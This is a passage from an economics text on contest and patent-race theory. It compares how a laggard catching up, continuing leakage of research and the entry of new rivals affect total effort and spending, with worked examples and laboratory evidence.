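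Published test results, patents and products on sale reveal a rival's ability, unless the relevant projects are confidential. The leader's behavior is better evidence of whether it can see that ability. If the leader's budget changes soon after news of the rival's progress, with its own prospects otherwise unchanged, it can see enough to respond. If the budget changes only after the rival releases a product, the calculation should include the leader's response only from that point.

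## Allowing for races over time and for continuing leakage

In the contests discussed so far, each side chooses its effort once. A drug race lasts for years, and each laboratory can change its budget as it learns how far the other has got. Even equally able rivals can therefore be separated by a gap in position. Most of the race models below show a discouragement effect, which Drugov and Ryvkin question only for static contests.

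### An early lead between equals

Take a best-of-three contest between two equally able rivals. Each match is a lottery contest, effort doesn't carry over to the next match, and the first to win two matches gets the prize of 1. The solution works backwards from the last match.

1. At 1–1, the decider is an ordinary lottery contest for the whole prize. Each side spends 0.25 and expects a net gain of 0.25.
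2. At 1–0, the leader gets 1 if it wins the next match and a position worth 0.25 if it loses, so the match is worth 0.75 to it. The laggard gets a position worth 0.25 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so the same match is worth only 0.25 to it. The leader wins three times out of four, and the two spend 0.188 between them.
3. The leader's position at 1–0 is therefore worth 0.672 and the laggard's 0.016. In the first match both compete for the difference of 0.656, and together they spend half of it.

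| Score | Combined spending in the next match | Leader's chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 0.328 | 50% |
| 1–0 | 0.188 | 87.5% |
| 1–1 | 0.500 | 50% |

One early win makes the leader seven times as likely as its rival to win the race, even though its ability is no greater. Spending drops after that win, then more than doubles if the rival catches up.

Barbieri and Serena (2022), in *Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players*, study how an organizer could get more effort out of this kind of contest. Their answer is to favor the loser of the first match in the second, by just enough to make that match even. In the example, this raises expected total effort only from 0.641 to 0.688. The later matches become closer, but an early win is worth less when the loser gets help, so first-match effort falls from 0.328 to 0.188.

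### When the laggard gives up

In a lottery contest, the laggard always makes a little effort, but in other models the laggard fares worse. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) sorts the outcomes of patent-race models into two main types. Either a slight lead makes the opponent drop out at once, or the leader gradually builds up its advantage.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show how a slight lead can end a race. Two firms research at a fixed pace, and each firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with the time it has already put in. The patent is worth pursuing for one firm alone, but not if both stay to the end. If one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other stays out.

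The argument uses backward induction. If both kept going, the early starter would be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against an active rival. The late starter would still expect a loss at that point and would quit. Both can foresee this, so the late starter has no reason to begin and stays out, even though discovery is partly luck and it might have won.

A follower will stay in this kind of race only if it has some prospect of becoming the favorite. Fudenberg and colleagues give two ways this can happen. If the research has two stages, a lucky follower may finish the first stage before the leader, and the leader may then quit. A follower can also catch up if the leader sees the follower's progress only after a delay.

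In the version with a delay, a firm can take one step per period, or two at more than twice the cost. It learns afterwards what its rival did. If both reach the finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins. Suppose one step costs 0.05, two steps cost 0.12, and the leader has one step to go.

| Laggard's position | What the firms do | Expected spending in the period |
|---|---|---|
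| Level | Both take two steps | 0.24 |
| One step behind | The leader takes two steps 76% of the time, and the laggard quits 86% of the time | 0.12 |
| Two or more steps behind | The laggard quits and the leader takes one step | 0.05 |

When the firms are one step apart, both have to be unpredictable. If the leader always took the cheap single step, the laggard would sprint and tie. If the leader always sprinted, the laggard would quit and the sprint would waste money. Once the laggard is two steps behind, it quits however big the prize is. With shorter delays, a smaller lead is enough to end the race, and with no delay, firms compete only when they are exactly level.

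In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) let rivals take turns and choose how far to move. The winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone, and its rival affects it only in the first stage, if at all. This matches the usual account, in which the leader coasts. But the firm that coasts need not be the one nearest the finish, because ability, patience and the value of the prize also matter. A laggard that steals enough to catch up in distance may still have no chance against a more efficient rival.

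Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *Multi-battle contests*, model each match as an all-pay auction. Suppose the laggard's unit cost is 2 in a best-of-three contest without luck. Total spending would be 0.5 in a single all-pay auction, but it is zero in the best-of-three. Even if the laggard won the first match, the leader would be willing to match the laggard's highest effort in the second, so competition would use up everything the laggard could hope to gain. The laggard therefore gives up at the start. If its unit cost falls to 1, the two spend the whole prize on the first match, on average, and the loser then quits. Dividing a contest into stages can thus make catch-up matter much more than in a single round, at least when luck plays no part.

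### Why effort peaks when rivals are level

These results are weaker when luck affects the race, but the pattern remains. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), also by Harris and Vickers, the leader works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap between them closes. Grossman and Shapiro get much the same result in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), which models a two-stage patent race where both firms increase their research if the follower catches up.

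The size of the effect is easiest to see in *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985), a doctoral thesis that solves a three-stage race. A firm's chance of completing its current stage in a short interval is proportional to its rate of effort, and its cost per unit of time is half the square of that rate. The table gives the thesis's effort rates for a prize of 1. The last column is calculated from those rates. Because one firm always wins eventually, expected total spending is the prize minus the two firms' combined expected net gains.

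| Stages left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort rate | Follower's effort rate | Expected spending until the finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.554 |
| 2, 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 | 0.405 |
| 2, 2 | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.474 |
| 1, 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 | 0.156 |
| 1, 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 | 0.295 |
| 1, 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

A leader with one stage left works less than half as hard when its rival has three stages left as when its rival has two. When its rival is two stages behind, it also works less hard than a leader with two stages left whose rival is one stage behind, so how close the rival is can affect effort more than how close the leader is to finishing.

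The table also shows that catching up can affect the pace of a race much more than total spending. Suppose the leader has one stage left and the follower, with two left, steals the result it is missing. The combined effort rate more than doubles, from 0.628 to 1.333, and the expected time to the finish falls from about 1.9 to 0.75. Expected spending rises by only 13 percent, from 0.295 to 0.333, because the firms spend much faster but for a shorter time. This catch-up should therefore concern someone worried about the speed of the race more than someone worried about wasted spending.

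Getting closer without drawing level can have the opposite effect. Konrad and Kovenock also consider races in which each match carries a small prize of its own, such as a cost saving in another production process. Suppose the rivals are equally able, the final prize is 1 and each match prize is 0.1. Expected spending per match is:

- 1.1 when both need the same number of further wins
- 0.055 when one side is a single win behind
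- 0.1 when it is two or more wins behind

When a laggard moves up from two wins behind to one, spending falls by almost half. At two behind, both sides compete only for the match prize. At one behind, the leader also has its lead to protect, so it is willing to outbid the laggard, which mostly backs off. But the match prizes keep even a laggard far behind from giving up completely, and it may still win the race. Past spending can't be recovered, so rivals who keep drawing level can spend more in total than the prize is worth.

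A laggard may also fight because losing brings a penalty. Gelder (2014), in *From Custer to Thermopylae*, adds this penalty and assumes that the rivals care more about the present than the future. The laggard then makes a last stand, and the leader defends its lead if the laggard threatens it. A penalty by itself only widens the difference between winning and losing, but discounting the future also gives the laggard a reason to postpone defeat. If the penalty is 1 and the laggard weights a penalty one period away at 90 percent of one today, postponing defeat by one match is worth 0.1 to it, even if it expects to lose the next match. Close finishes are common in this model when the penalty is large compared with the prize. Bankruptcy or military defeat may be such a penalty, so in those contests a wide gap is weaker evidence that the laggard will stop trying.

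### Innovation without a finishing line

In many industries, firms keep improving their products and there is no final prize. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2001), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, model an economy in which every industry has two firms. Each innovation cuts a firm's costs by a fixed proportion, and a firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can take the lead.

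A firm's immediate reward for research is the extra profit from the next step. Suppose each step cuts costs by 20 percent and customers see the two firms' products as identical, so the firm with lower costs takes the whole market. With industry sales of 1, level firms earn nothing, a firm one step ahead earns 0.20 and a firm two steps ahead earns 0.36. The next step therefore immediately adds 0.20 to the profit of a level firm, which innovates to escape competition, and 0.16 to the profit of a firm already one step ahead. It adds nothing immediately for a laggard, whose only reward is the chance to take the lead later.

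Easier imitation brings more firms level with their rivals, which is when they do the most research, but it also shortens the time a firm can profit from a lead. Aghion and colleagues find that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth, though it can slow growth in industries where competition is already close to its maximum. As imitation becomes very easy, growth falls towards zero.

Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues (2005) tested a related idea in *Competition and Innovation*, using British industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation was highest at a moderate level of competition, so the curve was an inverted U. They argue that stronger competition spurs level firms but discourages laggards, who have less to gain from catching up. As this explanation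 implies, the curve was steeper in industries whose firms were technologically close. Aamir Hashmi re-examined the relationship in 2013 and found it mildly negative among US manufacturers. He suggested that British firms had been closer to level than American ones. Both studies look at differences in the strength of competition rather than in the gap between firms, so they are only indirect evidence on leveling.

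### When the leader's work keeps leaking

A single theft improves the laggard's position or ability once. Leakage also gives the laggard part of whatever the leader does next. To compare the two, take the lottery contest between two equally able rivals and let a share s of the leader's effort also count for the laggard. The leader's score is x₁, the laggard's score is x₂ + sx₁, and the total score is

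D = (1 + s)x₁ + x₂

The leader wins with probability x₁/D. Four steps give the equilibrium.

1. The leader's next unit of effort adds (D − (1 + s)x₁)/D² to its chance of winning. The top of this fraction is just x₂, so the leader stops where x₂/D² = 1.
2. The laggard's next unit adds x₁/D² to its own chance, so it stops where x₁/D² = 1.
3. Both efforts therefore equal D². Putting this into the definition of D gives D = (2 + s)D², or D = 1/(2 + s).
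4. Each side spends D², so

total spending = 2/(2 + s)²

| Share that leaks (s) | Leader's chance of winning | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.320 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.222 |

(A share of 1 describes a leader whose every result reaches its rival, such as an AI lab that publishes everything.)

Continuing leakage lowers total effort more than a single theft that gives the laggard the same amount of progress. When s is 0.5, the leader's effort of 0.16 gives the laggard 0.08. A head start of 0.08 from a single theft would have lowered total effort only to 0.42, but with leakage it falls to 0.32, because the leader also cuts back, knowing that half of each further unit of effort will help its rival.

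If the laggard's unit cost is c, the same steps give total spending of 2c/(1 + c + cs)². At c = 2, leaking half of the leader's effort lowers spending from 0.444 to 0.25. In this model, leakage without catch-up always reduces spending.

The model assumes that leaked results help the laggard immediately and without any work on its part. In practice, a laboratory may need to run its own experiments to use them, in which case the effect that Sorokin and Matros call empowerment could offset some or all of the fall.

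### A catch-up that brings leakage with it

The same intrusion may give the laggard the leader's methods and a lasting view of its work. Suppose its unit cost falls from c to 1 and a share s then leaks. Spending before the theft was 2c/(1 + c)², and afterwards it is 2/(2 + s)². The two are equal when

s = (1 + c)/√c − 2

| Laggard's unit cost before the theft | Spending before | Spending after catch-up, no leakage | Leakage above which spending ends up lower than before |
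|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.480 | 0.500 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.320 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.500 | None |

The catch-up adds little spending if the rivals were already close, so even slight leakage outweighs it. It adds a lot if the laggard was far behind, and above a starting unit cost of about 6.9, even complete leakage doesn't cancel the increase.

The leakage thresholds are higher for effective effort, which counts each side's own work once. The laggard now gets more progress from each dollar, so the two sides can spend less in total and still produce more. If the laggard started at c = 2, it takes leakage of about 0.45 to bring effective effort back down to its earlier level, and if it started at c = 4, no amount of leakage is enough.

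### One theft or a series of them

The leader's expectations matter as much as its past losses. It can't take back the effort behind a result that has already leaked, but it can put less effort into work that it expects to leak. A best-of-three contest in which the loser of the first match evens the score at 1–1 by stealing shows how much these expectations matter.

| | Spending in the first match | Expected spending afterwards | Total |
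|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.328 | 0.313 | 0.641 |
| Theft that nobody expected | 0.328 | 0.500 | 0.828 |
| Theft that both sides expected | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A surprise theft raises total spending by 29 percent. But if both sides are sure that the loser will catch up by stealing, the first match decides nothing, so neither spends anything on it, and total spending falls by 22 percent. If they think there is a 50 percent chance of theft, expected spending is 0.570, still below the level without theft.

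So the first theft may intensify a race while the threat of later ones weakens it. Leakage that the leader hasn't noticed works more like a surprise theft. In the lottery contest with s at 0.5, an unsuspecting leader keeps spending 0.25 and the laggard spends only 0.125, for a total of 0.375. The total falls to 0.32 once the leader finds out and both adjust. An analyst should therefore ask whether the thief still has access and whether the leader believes it does.

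A rival that only copies can't pass the leader, however often it copies, and if each copy takes time it may never draw level. In the race models with little luck, rivals that are level compete far harder than rivals one step apart, so a copying rival that stays one step behind may cause much less racing than its rapid progress suggests.

### Spending on secrecy

The leader can also respond by trying to stop the leak, but in the model it gains little from doing so when the rivals are equally able. Leakage of 0.5 cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 40 percent and its spending from 0.25 to 0.16, so its expected net gain drops only from 0.25 to 0.24. It would therefore pay at most 0.01 to stop the leak completely.

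A leader has more to protect when it is more able than its rival. If the laggard's unit cost is still 2, the same leakage cuts the leader's expected net gain from 0.444 to 0.375, so the leader would pay up to 0.069 for secrecy. Secrecy often lowers productivity instead of requiring a fixed sum, for example when staff may not discuss their work with other teams. The more able leader would accept a rise of up to 27 percent in its unit cost to stop the leak, while a leader whose rival has fully caught up would accept only about 4 percent. These figures assume that a leader values the money it saves by easing off. A leader that cares mainly about winning would pay more.

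Successful secrecy restores the catch-up's effect on spending. Suppose a laggard's unit cost has fallen from 2 to 1 and it then receives half of the leader's work. Spending is 0.32, compared with 0.444 before the theft. If the leader stops the leak, spending rises to 0.5, plus the cost of secrecy, which produces no progress.

Secrecy can also hide how far ahead the leader is. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, delays in seeing a rival's progress keep a follower in the race, so a leader that conceals its results may fail to scare off its rival. *Preemption Games with Private Information* analyzes races in which firms keep their progress secret, and finds that stronger patent rights need not make them disclose more. A leader that fears theft therefore has to weigh protecting its results against showing the laggard that it is too far behind.

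## Comparing a laggard's catch-up with the arrival of a new rival

Catch-up turns a weak rival into a strong one. Entry leaves the laggard as able as it was and adds another contestant. To compare their effects on total effort, take a lottery contest in which one leader has a unit cost of 1, one laggard has a unit cost of c, and everyone chooses effort once. Then make one of three changes:

- *Catch-up*: the laggard's unit cost falls to 1.
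- *Weak entrant*: a new rival joins with the laggard's unit cost, c.
- *Strong entrant*: a new rival joins with the leader's unit cost, 1.

### The three changes in a lottery contest

The earlier formulas for several contestants give both totals.

With a weak entrant, effective effort is 2/(1 + 2c). The leader wins with chance (2c − 1)/(2c + 1) and each weak contestant with chance 1/(2c + 1), so

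total spending = (8c − 2)/(2c + 1)²

With a strong entrant, the laggard stays active only if c is below 2. Up to that point, effective effort is 2/(2 + c) and

total spending = 2c(4 − c)/(2 + c)²

From c = 2 upwards, the leader and the strong entrant have the contest to themselves, and both totals are 0.5.

| | Effective effort, c = 1.5 | c = 2 | c = 4 | Spending, c = 1.5 | c = 2 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
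| No change | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.480 | 0.444 | 0.320 |
| Catch-up | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Weak entrant | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.222 | 0.625 | 0.560 | 0.370 |
| Strong entrant | 0.571 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.612 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A strong entrant always has at least as large an effect on both measures as the laggard's catch-up. The effects are equal when the entrant drives the laggard out, because either change then leaves the leader facing one equally able opponent, either the entrant or the laggard who has caught up.

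The weak entrant's effect depends on the ability gap. The entrant raises spending more than either of the other changes when c is 1.5, but hardly matters when c is 4, because the leader still wins 78 percent of the time.

Individual spending shows where the totals come from. For c = 2:

| | Leader | Laggard | Entrant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.222 | 0.222 | – | 0.444 |
| Catch-up | 0.250 | 0.250 | – | 0.500 |
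| Weak entrant | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.560 |
| Strong entrant | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The weak entrant causes the leader to spend a little more and the laggard to spend much less. *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations: Addition or Deletion of a Player* (Matros, 2006) shows more generally that a new contestant in a lottery contest lowers everyone else's chance of winning but may raise or lower what each of them spends.

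### Where catch-up overtakes weak entrants

Setting the weak entrant's totals equal to 0.5 gives the crossing points. For effective effort, 2/(1 + 2c) = 1/2 gives c = 1.5. For spending, (8c − 2)/(2c + 1)² = 1/2 simplifies to

4c² − 12c + 5 = 0

The only solution above 1 is c = 2.5. Catch-up therefore adds more effective effort than one weak entrant when c exceeds 1.5, and more spending when c exceeds 2.5. Between those values, catch-up produces more progress than the weak entrant and uses up fewer resources.

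A contestant with unit cost c stays out once total effective effort reaches 1/c, so weak entrants with that cost can't push the total above this level, however many arrive. Catch-up therefore produces more effective effort than any number of them once c reaches 2.

Spending has a similar ceiling. As weak entrants multiply, each one's chance of winning shrinks towards zero, and the leader's chance falls towards 1 − 1/c. Total spending rises towards

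1 − (1 − 1/c)²

This equals 0.5 when c is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. Above that gap, no number of weak entrants can raise spending to the level that follows one catch-up. Below it, enough weak entrants can, but the number needed rises quickly with c, from one at c = 2.4 to four at c = 3 and fifteen at c = 3.3.

An analyst who can't estimate unit costs can infer c from the leader's initial chance of winning, because in this model the leader's odds against the laggard are c to 1.

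| Catch-up adds more than | In effective effort, if the leader's chance is above | In spending, if the leader's chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| One weak entrant | 60% | 71% |
| Any number of weak entrants | 67% | 77% |

### Entrants of other strengths

Most real entrants are neither exactly as weak as the laggard nor exactly as strong as the leader. Let the entrant's unit cost be e. With all three active, effective effort is 2/(1 + c + e), which is above 0.5 only if

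c + e < 3

An entrant adds more effective effort than the laggard's catch-up does when the entrant's and laggard's unit costs add up to less than 3. If the laggard's unit cost is 1.5, the entrant's must also be below 1.5. If the laggard's is 1.2, an entrant with a unit cost of 1.7 still adds more than catch-up.

Spending behaves less predictably. The table again starts from c = 2.

| Entrant's unit cost (e) | Total effective effort | Total spending |
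|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.444 | 0.568 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.560 |
| 2.5 | 0.364 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.444 |

An entrant of middling strength raises spending most. It is able enough to compete seriously but not so able that the laggard gives up, so all three contestants keep a real chance of winning. For c = 2, any entrant with a unit cost between 1 and 2.6 raises spending more than catch-up does. That range narrows as the gap widens and disappears when c reaches about 2.62. Beyond that gap, no single entrant weaker than the leader raises spending as much as catch-up does.

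An entrant can also be so strong that spending falls. Suppose one arrives with a unit cost of 0.25, making it four times as able as the old leader. Effective effort rises from 0.333 to 0.8, but the laggard drops out, the old leader becomes a distant second, and spending falls from 0.444 to 0.32. The claim that a strong rival raises spending is therefore safe only when the rival's ability is close to the leader's.

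### The same comparison without luck

In an all-pay auction, the weak entrant hardly matters because of each contestant's expected net gain. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel 2009) derives these gains without solving for the contestants' strategies. Total spending is then the value of the prize minus the sum of the gains.

With one laggard, the leader expects to gain 1 − 1/c. It can secure this by choosing an effective effort just above 1/c, the highest level worthwhile for the laggard. The laggard expects to gain nothing, so total spending is 1/c, as before.

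Adding any number of rivals with the same unit cost as the laggard leaves total spending at 1/c. Effort above 1/c would cost each of them more than the prize is worth, so the leader can still secure the same gain with the same effort. The weaker contestants all have an expected payoff of zero.

Siegel's general formula doesn't cover an exact tie between the laggard and the entrant, but Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) solve that case in *The all-pay auction with complete information*. They find many equilibria, all with the same expected gains. In one equilibrium, only a single weak contestant competes, and in another both compete in the same way. They also show that when two or more contestants tie for the lead, everyone's expected gain is zero and anyone weaker makes no effort. Total spending is therefore 1 after the laggard catches up or a strong entrant arrives.

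| | Spending, c = 1.5 | c = 2 | c = 4 | Effective effort, c = 1.5 | c = 2 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.556 | 0.375 | 0.156 |
| Weak entrant | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.538–0.556 | 0.362–0.375 | 0.152–0.156 |
| Catch-up or strong entrant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ranges reflect the different equilibria. Effective effort is highest when one weak contestant stays out and lowest when both compete in the same way, so a weak entrant can lower it but not raise it. The drop is small and depends on the entrant and the laggard having exactly equal ability. If the entrant is slightly less able, the equilibrium is unique and the entrant makes no effort.

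Baye and colleagues apply this to a regulator who awards a monopoly. Several identical firms lobby for it, while a consumer group with more at stake lobbies against them. A regulator who pockets the lobbying money collects the most when only one firm takes part.

A middling entrant affects spending here only if it is more able than the laggard. It then replaces the laggard as the leader's serious rival, and spending rises to 1/e. In the lottery contest, even an entrant somewhat weaker than the laggard adds to spending.

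An entrant that is much more able than the leader can reduce both total spending and total effective effort. If a rival with a unit cost of 0.5 joins a leader and a laggard with unit costs of 1 and 1.1, spending falls from 0.909 to 0.5 and effective effort from 0.868 to 0.75. This is the exclusion principle in reverse. Fang's result implies that effective effort can't fall this way in lottery contests.

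Entrants may also be good at some things and bad at others. Siegel considers three firms that lobby an official for a monopoly. Two have efficient lobbyists, and the third has a reputation that makes the first bit of influence cheap but finds high levels of influence very expensive. When the third firm joins, it competes and sometimes wins, but its spending displaces some of the others' and total spending doesn't change. This is because the third firm can't afford to reach the level of influence that limits the leader's gain.

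If the newcomer already has so much influence that the best lobbyist would have to spend the full value of the prize to match it, there is an equilibrium in which the newcomer wins and nobody spends anything. A rival that enters with enough finished work can therefore reduce effort in a contest to zero.

### How much luck it takes

Real contests usually involve some luck, so the all-pay results would be of little use if they failed whenever luck played a small part. *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (Ewerhart, 2015) gives conditions under which a slightly noisy contest has the same expected gains and total bids as the all-pay auction in every equilibrium.

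The pattern also appears when chances of winning depend on the difference between efforts rather than their ratio. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* shows that as luck matters less, at least two contestants keep competing, up to the second-ranked contestant's limit, and any others eventually drop out. But when luck matters moderately or a lot, at most one contestant makes any effort, and neither the lottery figures nor the all-pay figures describe such a contest.

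When luck matters more than in the lottery contest, entry gains an advantage over catch-up, at least in spending. Suppose the contest raises effective effort to a power r of 1 or less. Each contestant then spends r × p × (1 − p). Three steps show when a laggard's catch-up raises total spending more than the arrival of one weak entrant does.

1. After catch-up, each side wins half the time and total spending is r/2. With a weak entrant, it is r times one minus the sum of the squared chances. The two are equal when the squares add up to 1/2, which happens when the leader's chance is 2/3 and each weak contestant's is 1/6.
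2. Each contestant's effective effort is its spending divided by its unit cost. At those chances, the leader produces 1.6c times as much as a weak contestant.
3. The leader is four times as likely to win as a weak contestant, so (1.6c)ʳ must equal 4, which gives c = 4^(1/r)/1.6.

For the lottery contest this is 2.5, as before. When r is 0.5, it is 10, so a weak entrant raises spending more than catch-up does unless the laggard is less than a tenth as able as the leader. When luck largely decides the contest, adding a player matters more than making an existing one abler, because anyone who takes part has a reasonable chance of winning.

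Effective effort is much less sensitive to the amount of luck. At r = 0.5, the crossing point moves only from 1.5 to about 1.6. An analyst therefore needs a good estimate of luck to assess wasted resources, but only a rough one to assess progress.

### When the laggard closes only part of the gap

Full catch-up is an extreme case. A company that steals a rival's designs may lack the staff or equipment to use them as well. Suppose the laggard's unit cost falls from c to some lower value d that is still above 1. In the lottery contest, effective effort becomes 1/(1 + d), and it exceeds the weak entrant's 2/(1 + 2c) when

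d < c − 0.5

The laggard therefore has to lower its unit cost by more than 0.5, whatever the starting gap, to produce more extra progress than another equally weak rival would. That is a third of its cost when c is 1.5 but only an eighth when c is 4, so a proportionally modest improvement is enough when the leader is far ahead.

Spending requires a larger improvement.

| Laggard's starting unit cost | Unit cost at which its effect on effective effort matches a weak entrant's | Unit cost at which its effect on spending matches a weak entrant's |
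|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.07 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.20 |

A laggard that improves from 3 to 2.2 adds more progress than a weak entrant would, but less spending. In an all-pay auction, any improvement by the laggard raises spending more than a weak entrant would, because spending rises as soon as the laggard can put in more effort.

In both models, a strong entrant adds more to both measures than a laggard's partial catch-up does. A theft therefore adds less than another leading company would, unless the thief fully catches up with the leader.

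### When stolen technology also creates entrants

Stolen technology may not stay with the thief, because employees can leave to start their own companies or the thief can sell what it took. One theft can then both level the contest and bring in new rivals.

Suppose a technology lets a laggard that starts at c = 2 catch up fully, and also lets one outside company compete at the leader's level. In a lottery contest, the three equal contestants together spend 0.667 and produce 0.667 of effective effort.

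| | Total effective effort | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| The laggard catches up | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One outside company also reaches the leader's level | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Two outside companies do so | 0.750 | 0.750 |

With one outside company, spending rises by 0.222, a quarter of it from catch-up and the rest from entry. The change in effective effort is split evenly between the two. An assessment that counts only the thief's own improvement could therefore miss most of the effect on spending.

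The outside company has to use the technology well, though. Before the theft, any newcomer with a unit cost below 3 would have been active, but once the laggard is level with the leader, a newcomer with a unit cost of 2 or more stays out. If a company with a unit cost of 2 was about to enter anyway, the theft shuts it out, and the relevant comparison is with the contest it would have joined. Relative to that contest, the theft raises effective effort from 0.4 to 0.5 and lowers spending from 0.56 to 0.5.

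Entry also costs money, for example to build a factory or buy a license. In a lottery contest, each of n equal contestants expects a net gain of 1/n², before any entry cost. If entry costs 0.05, a fourth contestant joins because it expects to gain 0.0625, but a fifth would expect only 0.04 and stays out. In the all-pay auction, a newcomer facing two equal rivals expects to gain nothing, so even a small entry cost keeps it out. Its arrival wouldn't change total spending anyway, which is already 1.

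Winning may also be less valuable when the same technology has more owners, for instance because the winner can charge less. Three equal contestants together spend two thirds of the prize's value, and two spend half. If the spread of the technology cuts that value by more than a quarter, total spending is therefore lower than after catch-up alone. It would also fall if technology kept leaking from the leader, because the leader would have less incentive to work.

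### A decision rule

The table shows which change adds more to total effort, with full catch-up on one side and entry on the other.

| Who enters | Measure | Lottery contest | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival as able as the leader | Either | Entry if c is below 2, otherwise a tie | A tie |
| One rival as weak as the laggard | Effective effort | Catch-up if c is above 1.5 | Catch-up |
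| One rival as weak as the laggard | Spending | Catch-up if c is above 2.5 | Catch-up |
| Any number of rivals as weak as the laggard | Effective effort | Catch-up if c is 2 or more | Catch-up |
| Any number of rivals as weak as the laggard | Spending | Catch-up if c is above 3.41 | Catch-up |

To apply it to a real case:

1. **Choose the measure.** Use effective effort for the speed or amount of progress, and spending for the resources used up.
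2. **Estimate the entrant's strength.** If it would match the leader, entry does at least as much as catch-up, and luck affects only the size of the difference. If it would be far stronger than the leader, calculate the case directly, because total spending may fall.
3. **Judge how much luck there is.** If the abler side nearly always wins when it tries harder, catch-up beats any entrant weaker than the leader. If luck matters even more than in a lottery contest, raise the spending thresholds.
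4. **Estimate the gap.** Under the lottery rule, the leader's current odds against the laggard give c. For a single entrant of middling strength, check whether c + e is below 3 for effective effort, and calculate spending from the three chances of winning.
5. **Adjust for what the theft really changed.** Replace full catch-up with the unit cost the laggard will actually reach, and add any new rivals that the technology makes possible.

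Suppose the leader in a two-company drug race has a 75 percent chance of winning, and luck matters about as much as in a lottery. Then c is 3. A theft that brings the laggard level raises spending from 0.375 to 0.5. Adding one more company as weak as the laggard would raise it only to 0.449, and adding four would raise it slightly past 0.5. For a patient group that cares about progress, no number of added companies would match the theft, because total effective effort would stay below a third.

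## Checking the predictions against experiments and field data

In a laboratory, researchers can set the ability gap and record every point a contestant spends. Contests in the field have higher stakes and more experienced contestants, but researchers usually record performance, such as a golf score, because they can't observe effort directly. The laboratory results are therefore the closest test of the earlier calculations.

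### Leveling in a laboratory lottery

March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, ran almost exactly the two-contestant lottery contest solved earlier. At the Technical University of Munich, 192 people played 30 rounds each, with a randomly drawn opponent in every round. Each had 600 points per round to spend on lottery tickets. The prize was 200 points in the first 20 rounds and 1,000 in the last ten. In half the sessions, everyone got one ticket per point. In the other half, one player in each pair got two, so the weaker player had twice the unit cost. Those players switched roles halfway through the first 20 rounds and again halfway through the last ten.

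The table shows average spending per player in the later rounds, after players had time to learn. The predictions come from the earlier formulas.

| | Prize 200: predicted | Observed | Prize 1,000: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two equal players | 50 | 60.3 | 250 | 260.3 |
| Stronger player | 44.4 | 58.7 | 222.2 | 259.0 |
| Weaker player | 44.4 | 54.0 | 222.2 | 191.2 |
| Rise in the pair's spending from closing the gap | 12.5% | 7% | 12.5% | 16% |

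The totals support the usual claim about leveling, and so does effective effort. With the large prize, and with each of the weaker player's points counting half, effective effort rises 47 percent when the gap closes, from 355 to 521, compared with the 50 percent rise the model predicts.

The split of spending between the two players fits the model less well. The stronger player spent hardly less than a player facing an equal opponent, while the weaker one spent 27 percent less when the prize was large. March and Sahm conclude that only the weaker player is discouraged. The evidence is stronger that the weaker player is discouraged than that the stronger one is not. With the large prize, the stronger player's estimated cut is 1 point, with a standard error of about 22, so it is consistent with the 28-point cut that the model predicts. The weaker player's cut of 69 points has a standard error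 of 12 and is clearly larger than the model predicts.

In other experiments that March and Sahm review, experimenters may have missed the stronger player's response to small ability gaps because that response is small. When one player is twice as able as the other, the model predicts that the stronger player will spend 11 percent less than an evenly matched player would. Anderson and Freeborn found no significant difference at that ratio, and neither did Rockenbach and Waligora for their stronger players. At a ratio of 7 to 3 the predicted cut is 16 percent, and Fonseca found that both sides spent less. At 4 to 1 it is 36 percent, and Rockenbach and Waligora's stronger players did cut back.

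The weaker players' overall average also obscures a rise in their spending. With the large prize, they spent 155 points in the first three rounds and 230, close to the prediction, in the last three. Learning may explain the rise, but so may a change in who played the weaker role, which had passed by then from the more cautious half of the participants to the less cautious half.

### Why contestants spend more than predicted

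March and Sahm explain the stronger player's persistence by *disappointment aversion*. A favorite expects to win, so losing hurts more. In their model, a player who expects to win with chance q acts as if the prize were worth

γ = 1 + α + (β − α)q

times its real value. Here α is the pleasure of getting more than expected, and β is the pain of getting less, which is greater. Because the favorite has the higher q, it acts as if it valued the prize more than its rival does.

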